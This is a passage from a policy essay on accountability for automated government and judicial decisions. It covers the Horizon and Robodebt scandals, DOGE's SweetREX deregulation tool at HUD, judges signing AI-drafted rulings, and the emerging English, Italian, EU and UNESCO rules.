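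These were criminal trials, with defence lawyers and a high standard of proof, but the law made Horizon's records hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could use its output. After advice from the Law Commission, a law reform body, a presumption replaced this requirement, as Computer Weekly explains. Courts in England and Wales now assume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

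According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a defendant in principle needs little evidence to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. In practice, a sub-postmaster could see that the accounts did not balance but not why, because the error logs and the engineers who understood them were at Fujitsu. Robodebt's recipients similarly had to disprove a figure when the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated it.

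More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. The Post Office spent over £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, and in December 2019 the High Court's judgment exposed Horizon's faults. By June 2025, compensation schemes had awarded more than £1 billion.

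The police are still investigating. In June 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's top lawyer from 2015 to 2019, to a disciplinary tribunal, but only over her alleged failure to co-operate with the inquiry by giving oral evidence.

The presumption still applies after the scandal. In January 2025 the UK government published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing it. The web page still showed no outcome in September 2026. Probable Futures, a group of academics, wants prosecutors and software developers to have to show that a system is reliable. The government worries that proving every device worked correctly would slow down trials, including rape cases that depend on digital evidence. It suggests distinguishing ordinary digital evidence, such as text messages, from evidence that software itself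 generates. That seems sensible, because few defendants dispute that a phone stored a message correctly, whereas defendants in the Horizon cases often disputed the shortfalls the software had calculated.

### Why individual appeals did not stop a systematic error

Appeals work well for mistakes that differ from case to case. If one official misreads a payslip, the person affected can complain and a tribunal can correct the result. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case where it used averaging alone, and a ruling for one recipient did not help others unless the department chose to apply it more widely.

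The department had little financial incentive to accept the tribunal's reasoning. Suppose it raises 400,000 wrong debts of A$2,000 each, which is close to the scale of the refunds. Suppose also that 1% of recipients appeal, that all of them win, and that each appeal costs the department A$3,000 (the appeal rate, success rate and cost per appeal are invented). The defeats cost it A$20 million, including the cancelled debts, but the other 396,000 people still owe A$792 million on paper. A department that cared only about money would rather lose every appeal than give up those remaining debts. The 1% appeal rate could even make the scheme look successful, although, as with JudgeGPT, few appeals need not mean few errors.

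Trying cases separately also hides the pattern that would reveal a common cause. A court trying one sub-postmaster sees one unexplained shortfall, which theft could plausibly explain. Hundreds of shortfalls at branches using the same software would make a software fault much more plausible. The Post Office could have made that comparison, but a defendant could not. In Australia, Carney's rulings were private, so a recipient's lawyer could easily prepare a case without knowing that the tribunal had already rejected the method.

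An audit could have found the error quickly. If the 95% figure from 2014 was typical, an auditor who recalculated 20 averaged debts from payslips would probably have found about 19 wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms, that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings, and that officials have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. The NACC says the changes to the budget process and to the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place. But in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

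Publishing rulings would help people who appeal, but most Robodebt recipients never appealed. To protect them, the law could require an agency that loses on a point affecting other cases to either appeal or reopen all of those cases within a fixed time. Human Services would then have had to defend averaging openly in 2017 or give it up. The same duty would suit the housing tribunal. If one tenant proved that its model had counted the 30-day deadline in working days, the tribunal would have to search its files for every other case with that mistake, including those of tenants who had never complained.

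## SweetREX: an AI tool that judged US housing regulations

The Royal Commission could reconstruct Robodebt because it had the power to demand emails, drafts and legal advice. Outsiders know much less about SweetREX. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, brought this AI tool to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. SweetREX judged whether HUD's regulations had a proper basis in law and recommended which ones to eliminate. HUD has released the instructions for the staff who reviewed those recommendations, but not the prompt with the tool's instructions for judging regulations.

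### What Congress authorised

Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves the details to an agency. Suppose a statute tells HUD to make sure subsidised flats are "safe", and HUD requires landlords to fit guards on upstairs windows. The statute doesn't mention windows, so whether HUD went too far depends on how much Congress meant to leave to the agency by using such a broad word.

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves and cannot defer merely because the text is ambiguous. But the best reading may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, and lawyers can disagree about when it did.

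A former Labor Department official said in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* that the decision describes such grants of discretion only vaguely, and that it was "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgements about them. That is probably too strong, since a current model can set out the arguments for and against the window guards. Marking its answer is harder because, as with South Dakota's choice-of-law standard, an answer key would record only what its writers thought.

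SweetREX also assessed a different question, whether a statute *required* each section of a regulation. No statute requires the window guards, so the right answer is no, but the rule may still be lawful. Under the instructions to staff, however, a "NO" meant that the section "lacks a statutory basis".

Those instructions appear in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, a set of released slides and guides. They list nine criteria and attribute them to *Loper Bright* and Executive Order 14219 of February 2025. Four criteria concern legal authority, such as whether a rule has a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Three concern policy: whether a rule costs private parties more than it seems to benefit the public, holds back innovation or economic development, or unduly burdens businesses. The other two cover rules that merely repeat the statute and rules that classify people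 by race.

*Loper Bright* does not support the three policy criteria. A president can still pursue them, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations* reports that the February order openly sought to cut rules that did not fit the president's vision. But a tool that applies legal and policy criteria together can make an unwelcome rule look unlawful.

### From statute to draft repeal

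The main developer was Christopher Sweet, who had until recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government* reports that Sweet told colleagues the tool ran mainly on Google's Gemini models. For each section of a regulation, the software fetched the statutes that the regulation cited as its authority and gave them to the model. The slide on the model's inputs lists no court decisions, so the model presumably relied on the case law it had learned in training.

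The software then filled in a spreadsheet with one row for each section. Each row contained a finding on whether a statute required the section, an explanation, and a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete it. Staff in the relevant programme added their responses to the spreadsheet. When a lawyer uploaded the finished version, the software drafted the repeal documents for the lawyers to edit.

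According to the plan, the tool would also group the public's comments on a proposed repeal by argument. Staff would choose which arguments to address, and the tool would draft the final rule. The same tool would recommend a deletion, write the justification and summarise the objections. If it misread a statute at the start, it could repeat the mistake when reading a comment that pointed it out.

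According to the slides, the tool cut the time needed for each regulatory section by 93%, from about 36 hours to 2.4. The estimate assumed lawyers would need ten hours to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, and the tool 12 minutes. If a section did draw 100,000 comments, lawyers would have about a third of a second for each. The former Labor Department official called the assumptions about comments "wildly incorrect" and said this work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted out quickly. The tool may well have saved time, but the baseline is too unreliable to show how much.

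A DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 said HUD had already used the tool for "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. Three HUD employees confirmed a review of roughly this kind. According to the slides, researching a section and choosing what to keep takes about 1.2 hours even with the tool, so reviewing 1,083 sections would occupy 16 people full-time for two weeks. HUD has not said how many people took part. Its legal office had recently lost 39% of its staff, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

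### What staff heard and what the instructions required

The presentation told HUD's programme staff that they were "in control every step of the way". They had formal control, since they could reject any recommendation, but the instructions began, "We start with the position that the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case." Scott Langmack, who had joined DOGE from a property technology company, sent these instructions to HUD staff with the spreadsheets in emails of 27 May and 2 June 2025 (Langmack, 2025).

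The amount of work a reviewer faced depended on the answer:

| SweetREX's finding | To keep the section | To delete the section |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires it | Agree, then look for clauses to delete | Explain in about one sentence; review ends |
| No statute requires it | Explain in 3–4 sentences, then look for clauses to delete | Agree; review ends |

Reviewers who wanted to keep a section always had to consider deleting parts of it, while those who deleted the whole section could move on to the next row. Either way, they filled in a few tracking columns, and a lawyer was supposed to approve the result. Staff could also exclude a section altogether, for instance because HUD was already revising it separately.

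Supporters of the project could defend most of this. Rules normally stay in force because nobody gets around to removing them, and an administration elected on a promise to deregulate may reasonably ask officials to justify the ones they want to keep. Written reasons also help whoever has to settle a disagreement. James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, told the Washington Post that using AI creatively was a logical way to make progress in the limited time a president has.

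That defence works for a policy review but is weaker for a review that claims to report what the law requires, because a statute's meaning doesn't depend on whether a reviewer has time to write four sentences about it. The slides also said the tool would let every agency "easily meet the 10:1 cut ratio", the administration's target of ten rules cut for each new one. If the aim were only to find unlawful rules, nobody could honestly promise that before reading the statutes.

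### How to change the result without changing the model

The prompt can change the outcome by setting how much doubt is enough to flag a rule. Suppose that, given the arguments, a court is 70% likely to uphold the window guard rule. A model instructed to flag every rule without clear authority will probably flag this one, while a model instructed to flag only clear violations probably won't. Under the best-reading test, the rule should survive.

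One of SweetREX's slides is headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". HUD removed everything under the heading, so the threshold could be more reasonable than it sounds. But if it means that a rule fails unless its authority is beyond doubt, the tool applied a stricter test than the Supreme Court did. The experiments with opposing advocates also showed that models can be persuaded, and SweetREX's prompt, which was more than 8,000 words long according to the slides, had plenty of room for persuasion.

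The default determines what happens to recommendations that nobody examines properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool recommends deleting 300 sections and is wrong about 60. Staff have time to check half the recommendations, and they catch every mistake in that half.

| | Unchecked sections are deleted | Unchecked sections stay |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletions | 30 | 0 |
| Justified deletions | 240 | 120 |

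The model and the staff perform equally well in both columns. Deleting by default removes 30 rules that HUD should have kept, while keeping by default preserves 120 that it had good grounds to remove. An administration can prefer either kind of error, and the tool's accuracy doesn't determine which it should choose.

Having to explain objections affects even the sections that staff check. If reviewers let a third of the mistakes they notice pass because objecting takes too long, or because they fear annoying their superiors, mistaken deletions rise from 30 to 40. The completed spreadsheet would record those ten extra deletions as cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool.

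### What is known about its accuracy

One HUD employee who took part told the Post that SweetREX had made several errors. The employee said that in a few places "the AI read the language wrong" and so found that a regulation went beyond the statute. This is a single anonymous account with no exact count of the errors, so it can't establish an error rate, but it does show that some reviewers were reading the statutes closely enough to disagree with SweetREX.

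HUD declined to tell the Post how many regulations it was examining. According to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*, a HUD spokesperson said the work was meant to be "additive to the process" and not to replace staff's knowledge and decisions. HUD has published no figures on how often reviewers changed the tool's recommendations, so it is unclear whether the tool added to staff judgement.

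The DOGE presentation said four DOGE lawyers had "vetted and endorsed" the tool, but did not explain how. The documents HUD released include a table comparing "DOGE ai" with "Other ai" on 13 features. DOGE's tool gets a "Yes" for every feature and its rivals get a "No". The features include analysing long texts without crashing and counting the words eliminated, but not accuracy.

DOGE could have tested SweetREX on regulations that courts had already upheld or struck down, ideally in rulings too recent to be in the model's training data. It could also have rerun the tool on the same sections with a neutrally worded prompt. If the tool had flagged 400 of the 1,083 sections with its own prompt and 150 with the neutral one (both numbers are invented), reviewers would have known that 250 of the findings depended on the wording.

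It is not known whether HUD rescinded any rule on SweetREX's advice. The Daily Beast reported that DOGE had deleted 1,083 regulations, but the presentation mentioned only "decisions", which would include decisions to keep a section. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that no one can tell from them or from the Federal Register, where agencies publish rule changes. HUD did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed the tool.

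A court could still strike down a repeal. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give proper reasons for changing rules, and Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that the administration's attempts to avoid such requirements generally "don't stick". But a court would normally review only the reasons HUD published, and those could look respectable even if the draft had begun with a biased prompt.

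*FAR from the APA*, a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, warns of influences that HUD cannot see. A commercial model may have absorbed prejudices that the law forbids an agency to consider, and the usual federal purchasing rules make it hard to demand details of the training data. The commentary recommends slower, negotiated contracts. These would help HUD get details about the model, but HUD can publish the prompt without Google's agreement because government staff wrote it.

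### The dispute over the prompts

In March 2025, Democracy Forward, a legal non-profit that often sues the Trump administration, began asking federal agencies for records about their use of AI. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, subject to nine exemptions. The requests covered prompts, test results and outputs, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Democracy Forward sued HUD and the State Department after they produced no records.

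A second lawsuit named HUD and three other agencies, and included a records request sent to HUD on 15 August 2025, the day after WIRED reported on SweetREX. In their formal answer (U.S. Office of Personnel Management, 2026), HUD and the other defendants denied breaking the law or improperly withholding anything. They argued there that the court could not order the release of exempt records, but did not discuss whether prompts are exempt.

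HUD eventually released the slides and instructions but withheld more than 100 documents, as WIRED's *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* reported in July 2026. HUD relied mainly on Exemption 5, which protects discussions among officials before they reach a decision. For some files, its stated reason was "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input". One withheld file is named "RegulatoryAnalysisPrompt.pdf". For another, which apparently contains prompts for drafting rules, HUD also claimed a privilege that normally covers communications with the president and close advisers.

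John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the law contains no exemption for AI. Exemption 5 exists so that officials can advise one another frankly, and computers, he said, "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more sympathetic to HUD. He considers much of officials' chatbot use deliberative, because working through a question can take several prompts and officials do not disclose their Google searches when they look up how others have handled a problem.

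Fagan's argument fits an official who tries out ideas in a chat window, but it fits much less well when a team applies a standing prompt to more than a thousand sections of regulation. Such a prompt resembles a written policy on how to read statutes. HUD could reply that every recommendation was preliminary because staff made the final decisions. That reply is stronger the more control staff actually had, so the promise that they controlled every step also helps HUD keep the prompt secret.

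Releasing the prompt would probably do little harm. SweetREX compares regulations with statutes, so nobody submits evidence that could be written to suit the prompt, as landlords might if a tribunal published one. HUD (2026) reports that it tells people who request records, by letter, that it has considered whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation says agencies may waive this privilege even where it applies. Harper found no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for extending it to prompts, and neither Harper nor WIRED reported any court ruling on the point in July 2026.

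People who have lost something through a government decision can sometimes learn more about how AI was used in it by suing. DOGE also used ChatGPT at the National Endowment for the Humanities, where it cut research funding. The resulting lawsuit produced video depositions in which DOGE members answered questions about this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A tenant whose window guards depended on a repealed HUD rule might also be able to sue, but HUD would not have to mention in the repeal notice that an AI tool had recommended the repeal. WIRED reports that no US law requires the government to disclose when it uses AI to make rules.

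### The inventory that did not list it

Federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with limited exceptions. The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop found that HUD's inventory did not include SweetREX, although HUD's *AI Compliance Plan* names public trust in federal AI as one of its main goals.

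HUD may have left SweetREX off its inventory for an innocent reason, such as having abandoned the tool after a trial or regarding it as DOGE's. Political embarrassment doesn't always keep a tool off such a list. FedScoop reported that the US health department disclosed two tools that search grants and job descriptions for conflicts with the president's orders on diversity. But someone who relied on HUD's inventory would have had no reason to ask for SweetREX's prompt. Democracy Forward knew what to ask for because employees had talked to journalists.

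Even a complete inventory would show only that a tool exists. An agency could let people check the tool's legal conclusions by publishing the prompt, the model version and the relevant spreadsheet rows, including any staff objections, with each proposed repeal. Opponents could then run the same sections through a neutral prompt during the comment period, and the agency would have to answer them before repealing the rule. They would still need assurance that the agency had used the published prompt. Tamper-evident logs or advance commitments could provide it.

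## Judges who sign text written by AI, and the rules courts have adopted

HUD's staff could reject SweetREX's recommendations, but outsiders cannot tell how often they did. Litigants face a similar uncertainty when a judge signs a ruling that AI helped write. The signature makes the judge responsible for every word, and courts that allow AI rely on this as their main safeguard. Its strength depends on whether judges check what they sign and what happens when they don't.

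Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told a Stanford conference in April 2026 that over 60% of US federal judges had tried AI at least once in their work (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). Learning what they use it for is harder. Only about 15 of the 135 judges surveyed in San Diego County responded, and most judges there did not want to discuss the subject.

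### Two withdrawn rulings

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had let a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company go ahead, in an opinion that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

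Neither judge mentioned AI at the time. Both explained in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help with the draft. Both said the text had gone out before the usual review, and both tightened their procedures.

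The parties got the rulings withdrawn quickly because anyone with a legal database can discover that a quotation is false. They could not find out how the errors got there until a senator sent a letter, which ordinary litigants can't expect. If the intern's research had been accurate, probably nobody outside the judge's office would have learned that AI was used.

### A judge whom the losing party could not sue

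In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, so the immunity did not apply.

Gloria Navarro, a federal judge in Nevada, dismissed the case in August 2026, and the law professor Eugene Volokh published her reasoning on Reason. Under that reasoning, immunity depended on what kind of act the judge had performed, not how she had performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this ruling concerned a case pending before the judge, so she was immune. Navarro therefore did not have to decide whether the allegation was true, and the same reasoning would protect a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin.

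Such broad protection makes sense because, if suspected AI use were enough to remove immunity, the loser of any case could allege it and force the judge to defend the ruling in a second court. Volokh points out that the litigant could still appeal within the state courts or complain to the body that disciplines state judges. But neither route would compensate him for what he lost because of the ruling.

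### A chatbot's reply in an Italian judgment

A judge in Oristano, Sardinia, who handles minor civil cases, left part of a chatbot's reply in a judgment against a local company. Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* quotes the leftover text in Italian, which began, in translation, "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment." The chatbot added that the paragraph would fit the approach the judge wanted to take.

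The company appealed, and in July 2026 the appeal court in Cagliari rejected its argument. The court accepted that the judge had used generative AI to write part of the judgment, but held that this did not prove the judge had let the software interpret the law, weigh the evidence or decide the case. The company has since taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*.

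The pasted sentence gives some support to both sides. It suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach and only wanted help with the wording, which is less worrying than asking the chatbot who should win. But the paragraph it introduced was the reasoning. Matteo Pinna, who heads the Cagliari bar association, said in L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* that judges show in their reasons that they have understood the case, and that a judge who delegates them may not notice if the argument fails. Many judges discover while writing that a conclusion that seemed obvious is hard to justify, and they change it. A chatbot that can justify either result removes that difficulty.

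The full conversation would show what the judge asked for and whether the judge had reached a conclusion before asking. Without it, the company had only one stray sentence to prove delegation.

Italian lawyers also complained of a double standard. A few months before the Cagliari decision, Open's *Siracusa, avvocato sanzionato per aver usato quattro sentenze inventate dell'AI* (2026) reported that a court in Sicily had ordered a lawyer to pay about €30,000 over four citations. The rulings he cited existed, but they concerned other subjects and did not contain the passages he quoted. The court inferred that he had used AI without checking the sources and treated this as gross negligence.

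The two cases are less alike than the complaint suggests, because the lawyer gave the court false information and nobody showed that the Oristano judgment contained any. A closer comparison is a Turin appeal court judgment that cited nonexistent legal principles, probably because of AI. Italy's Supreme Court annulled it, according to Il Dubbio's *Sì all'umanità del diritto contro l'IA truffaldina che genera processi artificiali*. The judges' use of false authorities therefore did have consequences, but the remedy was a new decision, whereas the Sicilian lawyer had to pay personally.

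### What each remedy can reach

These cases involved four kinds of accountability, which do different jobs:

| Route | What it can do | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Reverse or annul the ruling | A careless decision with plausible reasons |
| Discipline | Reprimand or remove the judge | The harm to the losing party |
| Civil lawsuit | Compensate the losing party | Nearly all judicial acts, in the US |
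| Disclosure | Reveal that the judge used AI, and how | Any error that nobody then pursues |

Appeals work best when the error appears in the text of the decision, so a party who suspects that the judge never read the file will usually have to find another ground of appeal.

A judge can be disciplined for carelessness even when the result was right. In March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had supplied. Judge Yvonne Campos said at the Stanford conference that the ruling, *Campos v. Munoz*, put judges on notice that they could face discipline for signing AI-generated work unchecked, Saxena reports. The position in Italy is less clear because Italian law defines judges' disciplinary offences specifically, as Rita Sanlorenzo, a senior prosecutor at Italy's Supreme Court, explains in *La responsabilità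 disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*. A judge who breaks an ethical rule on AI therefore commits a disciplinary offence only if the conduct also falls within one of those definitions.

Other ways of correcting errors often depend on disclosure, although disclosure corrects nothing by itself. A useful notice would name the AI tool and the task it was used for. If every judgment carried the sentence "The court may have used AI tools in preparing this decision", readers would soon ignore it, and it would not help them distinguish a judge who used AI to correct her grammar from one who asked a chatbot how to decide the case.

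Publishing the whole conversation would go further, but judges could reasonably object. Courts keep judges' notes and discussions with clerks confidential so that judges can try out ideas they later reject. A judge who asks a chatbot for the best argument against her own view is doing her job well, but if the conversation were published, the losing party would quote the answer on appeal. A court could instead keep the conversations under seal and let an appeal judge or disciplinary body read them when a party has raised a serious doubt. The stray sentence in the Oristano case would surely have been enough to justify such a review.

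### England: approved tools and a personal signature

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful". He said he already knew the answer to the task he gave it, so he could tell whether its text was acceptable, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Already knowing the answer is a sensible test for safe use, but it would rule out much of what makes AI attractive to a busy judge, such as summarising a file the judge has not read.

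On 9 October 2026 Birss issued the judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes its approach as "cautious but positive". AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A judge must review, verify and approve all AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

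Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. These restrictions protect confidential files, but they also prevent the tool from looking up citations online, so the judge or a clerk has to do it. The judiciary has started with lower-risk work, such as transcribing hearings, redacting documents and building chronologies. Its pilots have examined how much human checking the output needs, and publishing those results would help outsiders assess whether the review requirement is realistic.

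A steering group chaired by Birss approves new tools and hears concerns about them. The statement, as quoted by Legal Cheek, makes this group the "sole route for oversight" of AI tools. Central approval is better than leaving each judge to choose a chatbot, and judicial independence is a good reason to keep ministers out. But this arrangement means that judges are supervised only by other judges, with no outside auditor.

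The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also covers clerks and other support staff. Covering staff matters because an intern and a clerk caused the errors in the two American rulings. Under the guidance, judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so an English judge can follow the rules without telling the parties that AI summarised their evidence.

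Birss has said it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for a non-existent case, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. He is right that the excuse should fail. Under that rule, the judge is to blame for any mistake someone later finds, but we still don't know how many mistakes judges will catch before they sign.

### Italy, the European Union and UNESCO

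Italy put the same principle into Law 132 of September 2025, which reserves for judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Vincenzo Amato, president of the Cagliari trial court, told L'Unione Sarda that AI may help with organisation, research and ancillary tasks. The law sets no specific penalty for a judge who delegates more than that, so enforcement depends on ordinary appeals and disciplinary proceedings. The Cagliari decision shows how hard it is for a party to prove a breach.

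Rules on judges' use of AI age quickly. The body that governs Italy's judges adopted its own recommendations in October 2025 and updated them nine months later, on 22 July 2026, according to Iannone (2026).

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would begin to apply, but the EU's "digital omnibus" package of amendments moves it to 2 December 2027.

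The Act does not forbid AI from advising judges on outcomes, as Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, pointed out in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in August 2026. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, so it fits a product sold to courts better than a general chatbot that a judge opens on a personal phone. And a judge with a well-designed screen for reviewing drafts may still lack the time to read them.

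European data protection law also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects "based solely on automated processing". A court could argue that a judge's signature means the decision is not solely automated. The strength of that argument depends on whether the judge considered the case or spent only thirty seconds on it.

UNESCO published guidelines on AI for courts in December 2025. They contain 15 principles covering AI systems from development to use, according to HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases*. The guidelines are not binding, but they may help courts that have no other guidance. In UNESCO's 2024 survey, 44% of judicial staff had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received any AI training or information.

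| Rules | Forbid | Require | Leave unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| English position statement | AI determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning | Approved tools and a judge's review of all output | Outside checks on whether the review was real |
| Italian law | Delegating decisions on law, facts or evidence | A judge's own decision | Delegation that the parties cannot prove |
| EU AI Act | Nothing that would stop AI advising judges | Systems that people can oversee effectively | Careful oversight by a busy judge |
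| UNESCO guidelines | Nothing with legal force | Nothing with legal force | All 15 principles, unless a court adopts them |

The Gujarat High Court in India prohibits AI for drafting orders and for sentencing but permits it for research and "support in drafting", according to the Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. A judge could easily move from permitted support to prohibited drafting by asking AI to clarify a sentence, then a paragraph, and then to write a new paragraph.

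Sundaresh Menon, Singapore's chief justice, thinks the case for using AI in a judge's work is strongest for gathering information, weaker for analysing the material or proposing outcomes, and weakest for formulating the reasons, according to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026). By that ranking, the Oristano judge used AI for the least appropriate task, even if the decision was the judge's own.

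ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that South African judges were already using AI in October 2026, while their draft policy was unfinished. One of them, Judge Ingrid Opperman, distinguishes AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". A 2025 South African case shows why AI shouldn't be the final verifier. Judge E. Bezuidenhout asked ChatGPT about doubtful authorities that a party had cited, and it confirmed a case that the court could not find anywhere. Today's models would probably do better, but a judge who uses one chatbot to check another's citations still hasn't looked at the source.

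### Do judges simply accept what a machine suggests?

Field evidence on risk scores gives less reason to worry about automation bias than critics often assume. *Man and machine* concludes that judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

This evidence may not apply to drafts, because the survey covers predictions such as the risk of reoffending and leaves out software that writes documents. A judge can ignore a risk score of 8 without doing any extra work. To reject a ten-page draft, she has to find the flaw and write something else, which takes longer than signing it. The draft also gives her reasons that already sound like a judge's, whereas with a score she has to supply her own. Even the Polish examiners, who were looking for mistakes, thought at first glance that the models' judgments were correct.

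The JudgeGPT trial could not show how much of the tool's output judges adopted, and no one has yet reliably measured how often judges miss errors in AI drafts during ordinary work.

Vos expects judges' checking to get worse. In his August lecture he discussed Chinese courts, where AI advises on criminal sentences and a human judge makes the final decision. He wondered how carefully judges would check such systems as confidence in them grows. If a judge receives 1,000 decisions, he said, pressure of time and money will "inevitably" lead the judge to approve the machine's recommendations. He also thought some judges would probably be tempted to use AI outside their courts' guidance.

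Vos makes this prediction even though he uses language models every day, thinks critics exaggerate their faults, and says lawyers and judges have no choice but to embrace them. He worries that because AI can produce "assistance" much faster than a person can check it, it is hard to keep decisions that a machine assists separate from decisions that it makes.

Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, is worried about how AI is used before a decision is drafted. In June 2026 she warned of a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised decisions, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*. A judge who carefully checks the reasoning in a draft may still rely on an AI summary of the evidence. If the summary leaves out a tenant's photograph of the undamaged floor, the result can be wrong even if the reasoning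 is flawless. Models are bad at noticing such omissions, and a judge can't notice them without opening the file.

### A thousand drafts

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the quality of the review matters. Suppose that the housing tribunal's model produces 1,000 drafts, of which 50 (5%) reach the wrong result. A careful member spends 15 minutes on each draft and catches 60% of the errors, while a hurried one spends five minutes and catches 20%. Assume also that neither member changes a correct result to a wrong one.

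| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 250 hours | 83 hours |
| Errors caught | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions signed | 20 | 40 |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 97% | 99% |

The careful review takes more than six working weeks and the hurried one about two, but twice as many wrong decisions go out after the hurried one. Both reviews average one error caught for every 8.3 hours of work, so a manager who measured productivity by errors caught per hour would see no difference between them.

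The approval rates are also nearly the same. In this example, the careful reviewer approves 97% of drafts, a rate that would look like rubber-stamping if a tribunal published it.

Careful review becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If only 1% of drafts were wrong, the same 250 hours of review would catch six errors, or one every 42 hours. The member would read about 166 drafts for each error she caught. Few people stay alert through that, and cutting review would be an obvious way for a tribunal with a backlog to save time. This supports Vos's prediction even if judges aren't lazy.

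Reviewers can also make things worse. If the careful member wrongly changed 2% of the 950 correct drafts, she would add 19 errors and leave 39 in total, almost as many as the hurried member would. In one study of bail decisions, only a minority of judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them.

Supporters of AI can point out that even the hurried review leaves 40 errors, half the 80 that unaided members would make at the illustrative 8% error rate given for human judges at the start. A tenant might reasonably prefer the system with fewer errors. But the tribunal has told her that a member reads every file before signing, and if the member is only skimming drafts, what it told her is false even though the results have improved. It would be more honest for the tribunal to say that the model decides routine cases and a person checks some of them, and to defend that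 arrangement openly.

A tribunal can measure how well its members review drafts by mixing 50 deliberately flawed ones into their usual work, without telling them which ones are flawed, and withdrawing them before anyone sends them out. The flaws should include omitted evidence as well as false citations. With 50 such drafts, a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 20%. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the flawed drafts would take 12.5 hours of members' time.

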